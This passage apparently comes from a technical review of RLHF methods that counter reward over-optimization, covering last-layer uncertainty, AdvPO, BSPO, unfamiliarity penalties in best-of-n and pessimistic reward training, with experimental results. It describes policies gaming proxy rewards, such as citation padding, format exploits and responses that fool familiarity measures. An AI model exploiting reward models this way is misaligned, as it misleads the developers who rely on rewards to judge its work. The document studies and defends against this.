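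$$M=\begin{pmatrix}400&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Five reward models all give 1 point for each unit of the first feature. For each citation they give 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 points, which they inherited from the same pretrained model. With $b=1$, two responses compare as follows:

| Response | Features | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Last-layer uncertainty | Mean minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
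| Full answer, no citations | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Thin answer, six citations | (1, 6) | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The five reward models give the second response nearly the same score, so it stays far ahead even when the lowest score is used. The last-layer formula deducts 3 points from it because the data contain almost no evidence of what a citation is worth.

If people then compared 100 responses with the features (1, 6), the uncertainty of such a response would fall from 3.00 to 0.10 whichever responses they preferred, since $M$ contains features but no labels. The formula therefore can't detect a bias that labelers apply consistently to familiar responses. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, about 8% of the compared responses were lists, so lists would probably count as familiar too.

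Once $M^{-1}$ is known, the estimate takes about 17 million multiplications for a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features, far fewer than running the reward model requires.

### An adversary that changes the weights

The simplest use of the estimate is to deduct $U$ from each response's reward. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prefer a less pessimistic version, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), in which an adversary picks one set of weights for the whole policy from those within the error bound. If $g$ is the average feature list of the policy's responses minus that of a set of good reference answers, the adversary can lower the policy's advantage over those answers by exactly

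$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

Averaging the features before computing the uncertainty can greatly reduce it. In the two-feature example, suppose the second feature can also be negative and a policy produces responses with features (1, 3) and (1, −3) equally often. Each response has an uncertainty of 1.50, but their average is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of 0.05. If the model overrates the first response because of a wrong weight on the second feature, it underrates the other by the same amount. This cancellation depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features.

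Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did better when it took the minimum over its sampled rewards separately at each step, perhaps because it had only a limited set of samples. That reason doesn't apply to AdvPO, whose adversary can choose any weights within the bound.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues first checked whether the uncertainty tracked the reward model's errors. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and no KL penalty, and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't help. The rise in last-layer uncertainty is limited evidence that it tracks errors, because anything that grows during training, including KL divergence, would also correlate with the gap.

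In the same setting, ordinary PPO overoptimized. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed at a small KL divergence, although β was zero.

For the main comparison, they trained reward models on human preferences and kept a KL penalty of β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost (the rest were ties):

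| Opponent | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% – 20.0% | 75% – 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% – 25.0% | 55% – 39% |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0% – 30.5% | 77% – 20% |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 65.5% – 19.0% | 84% – 16% |
| Last-layer uncertainty, deducted per response | 36.0% – 24.5% | 67% – 30% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% – 30.5% | 74% – 17% |

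AdvPO beat every baseline, but much of its lead on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by nearly the same margin as plain PPO did. The fairest test of the uncertainty estimate is to compare AdvPO with PPO that uses the same reference answers. In that comparison, AdvPO's lead on summaries was measured on 100 prompts, and two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in ten. Its lead on assistant replies, measured on 200 prompts, is slightly stronger evidence.

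The rules for choosing checkpoints also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which could easily be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising.

### How well calibrated the estimates are

*RewardUQ* compared a last-layer estimate with ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, and a method that randomly switches off some features to get several scores from one model. Its last-layer method uses the same square-root formula, but builds the matrix from the difference between the two responses' features in each pair. This is safer because Bradley-Terry training depends only on these differences. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons provide no evidence about how much politeness should affect the reward, but a matrix summed over single responses would still count every response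 as evidence about it.

For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods were similarly well calibrated. Their predicted probabilities that people would prefer one response differed from the actual frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower limits on these probabilities were wrong by less than 0.01 on average. Their calibration was similar partly because the researchers considered only settings that had passed a calibration threshold on validation data. Very wide limits would also have a low error without being useful.

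They therefore ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The last-layer method came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when trained on one of the three datasets. The model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

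Without any reinforcement learning, these tests don't settle whether last-layer estimates work better than ensembles during training.

### Blocking tokens that the data do not support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measures familiarity one token at a time. The reward model keeps its original language-model output alongside the new layer that gives the score. Training on the comparisons teaches it to score responses and to predict the next token in them. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability, given the text so far, is below 0.0001.

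PPO trains a second network (the critic) to predict the eventual reward of an unfinished response. Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO) sets the critic's target to −15 after an unsupported token and keeps the usual target after other tokens. Because −15 is lower than any reward the policy could get, the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, also affects the choice among supported tokens.

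In theory, BSPO converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. This doesn't guarantee a high true reward, because the reward model can still be wrong about that policy's responses.

To test whether unsupported tokens signal errors, the researchers collected responses from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of the pairs with supported responses and on 58% to 62% of the others. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of this drop may come from heavier optimization rather than unfamiliarity.

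The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. The baselines included a KL penalty and two ensembles of four reward models, one using the minimum and one the variance rule. Most of the baselines overoptimized. In a comparison with KL penalties of several strengths, BSPO also kept improving at larger KL divergences. The published algorithm retains a KL term, but the paper's list of settings gives no coefficient for it, so its strength is uncertain.

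A smaller test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates against the initial model were:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble's performance stayed roughly level while BSPO's kept improving. This is useful evidence because the judge did not supply the labels used to train a proxy, though the test has only two checkpoints for each method.

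BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001. It improved more slowly at 0.0000001 and at 0.001, where it probably blocked acceptable tokens. The method also has no good way to handle a prompt unlike any in the comparisons, for which every response may be unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Subtracting unfamiliarity in best-of-n

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that reinforcement-learning researchers use to encourage exploration, turning its bonus for new situations into a penalty. In the original technique, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed one, and the agent receives a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, since a poor prediction suggests that the situation is new.

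Yu and colleagues train their predictor on responses sampled from the policy to reproduce the features in one of the reward model's hidden layers. This requires prompts but no human labels. The method then subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each response's proxy reward and returns the response with the highest result. The prediction error measures distance from the policy's typical responses, which they use as a substitute for the reward model's training data. In this respect, the method is closer to a KL penalty than AdvPO or BSPO is.

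The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the predictor saw only responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, which is about 5.2 nats:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

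Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. Ignoring the reward model worked best on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The penalty helped on those two benchmarks mainly because the reward model was so bad.

Format may explain part of the result. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong solution without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 responses under the reward model, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, from a different problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution that had the required line from 976th to first. BIG-Bench Hard contains many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score much more than 1.7%, so the reward model may have been selecting responses whose answers the grader could not read. Favoring familiar responses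 would correct that, even if it did not identify good reasoning.

The paper's main tables don't compare this method with an ensemble or a KL penalty. At n = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network's features. More elaborate predictors had about half the error of the simple ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses.

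### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The methods above compute a separate measure of unfamiliarity. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead build pessimism into the reward model with an extra round of training, which they call PET. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Training then changes the reward model to reduce

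$$r(\text{selected response})-r(\text{reference response})+c\times\text{prediction loss}$$

The prediction loss is the usual one on the human comparisons, and $c$ was 10. Lowering the selected response's score increases this loss if the comparisons show that the response is good, but barely increases it if they provide little information about the response. The result resembles worst-case aggregation over every reward model that fits the data reasonably well, although training produces only one model.

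Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts with PPO. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared their summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

The supervised model scored 25.6%. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward did not and scored 40.8%. This supports the paper's claim that a pessimistic reward can make the penalty unnecessary, at least in this setting. The result doesn't show an important improvement over ordinary practice, because it is only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, and the table gives no margins of error. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the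 win rate, but a smaller β might not have.

The theory doesn't explain the success at 114 nats. Its guarantee covers best-of-n policies for which the comparisons provide good coverage, and best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. If the sampled policy produces an exploit once in a thousand responses, the exploit appears in 6% of batches of 64, but a one-in-a-million exploit appears in only 0.006%. PPO could still reach the rarer exploit gradually. Either the pessimistic reward model generalized well beyond the responses it saw in the extra training, or the policy didn't find the remaining exploits.

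PET also helped where there was little sign of overoptimization. With the ordinary reward, the best-of-n win rate was still rising, from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128. With the pessimistic reward, it was 38.2% and 36.8% at the same values of n. Part of the benefit may therefore come from scoring ordinary responses more accurately.

In a second task, continuing film reviews positively, the policy trained without a KL penalty scored 98.3% for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for PPO with the penalty. This result is weak evidence on whether developers can drop the penalty, because a sentiment score alone can miss degenerate text. On a similar task, Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized policy wrote strings of cheerful words. Xu and colleagues did not compare PET with an ensemble.

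### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a good response can also be unlike the data, so a rule that blocks all such responses blocks some good ones. In the BSPO experiment, the proxy was still correct on about 60% of the pairs with unsupported responses.

The problem is most serious when the aim is to improve on what the policy usually writes. Best-of-n is useful because one of many samples may be unusually good. A predictor trained on the policy's typical responses may give that sample a large penalty because it is unusual. PET avoids a fixed penalty for distance, and its policy at 114 nats shows that a good policy can be far from the reference. But PET can lower the score of a good new response if no comparison supports it.

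Long responses are also a problem for BSPO. If 0.5% of the tokens in good text fell below the threshold, a good 200-token response would contain at least one of them 63% of the time. The policy can often choose a more common word instead, but not when the answer needs a rare name or technical term.

Tuning the penalty's strength helps only up to a point. Zhang, Ton and colleagues say that a large $b$ makes AdvPO too cautious, while a small one may exclude the true reward from those the adversary can choose. They picked $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by monitoring validation reward and uncertainty. Asking people to compare some of the unfamiliar responses would address the problem more directly, because the comparisons can show which responses are good as well as reduce the uncertainty.

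The methods can also make the opposite error, when a bad response looks familiar. An answer that gives the wrong distance to the Seattle airport, as some did in Coste and colleagues' experiment, may have the same features as one that gives the right distance. The last-layer formula then gives both answers the same uncertainty. Their individual tokens may also be equally familiar. Training a reward model can make this worse, because it doesn't push the model to represent a difference that never affected people's choices in the comparisons.

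Optimization can then exploit the measure of familiarity as well as the reward, by finding responses with ordinary features and faults that those features don't capture. Low uncertainty after training with AdvPO is therefore only weak evidence that the reward is accurate. The same is true of low disagreement after training with the variance rule.
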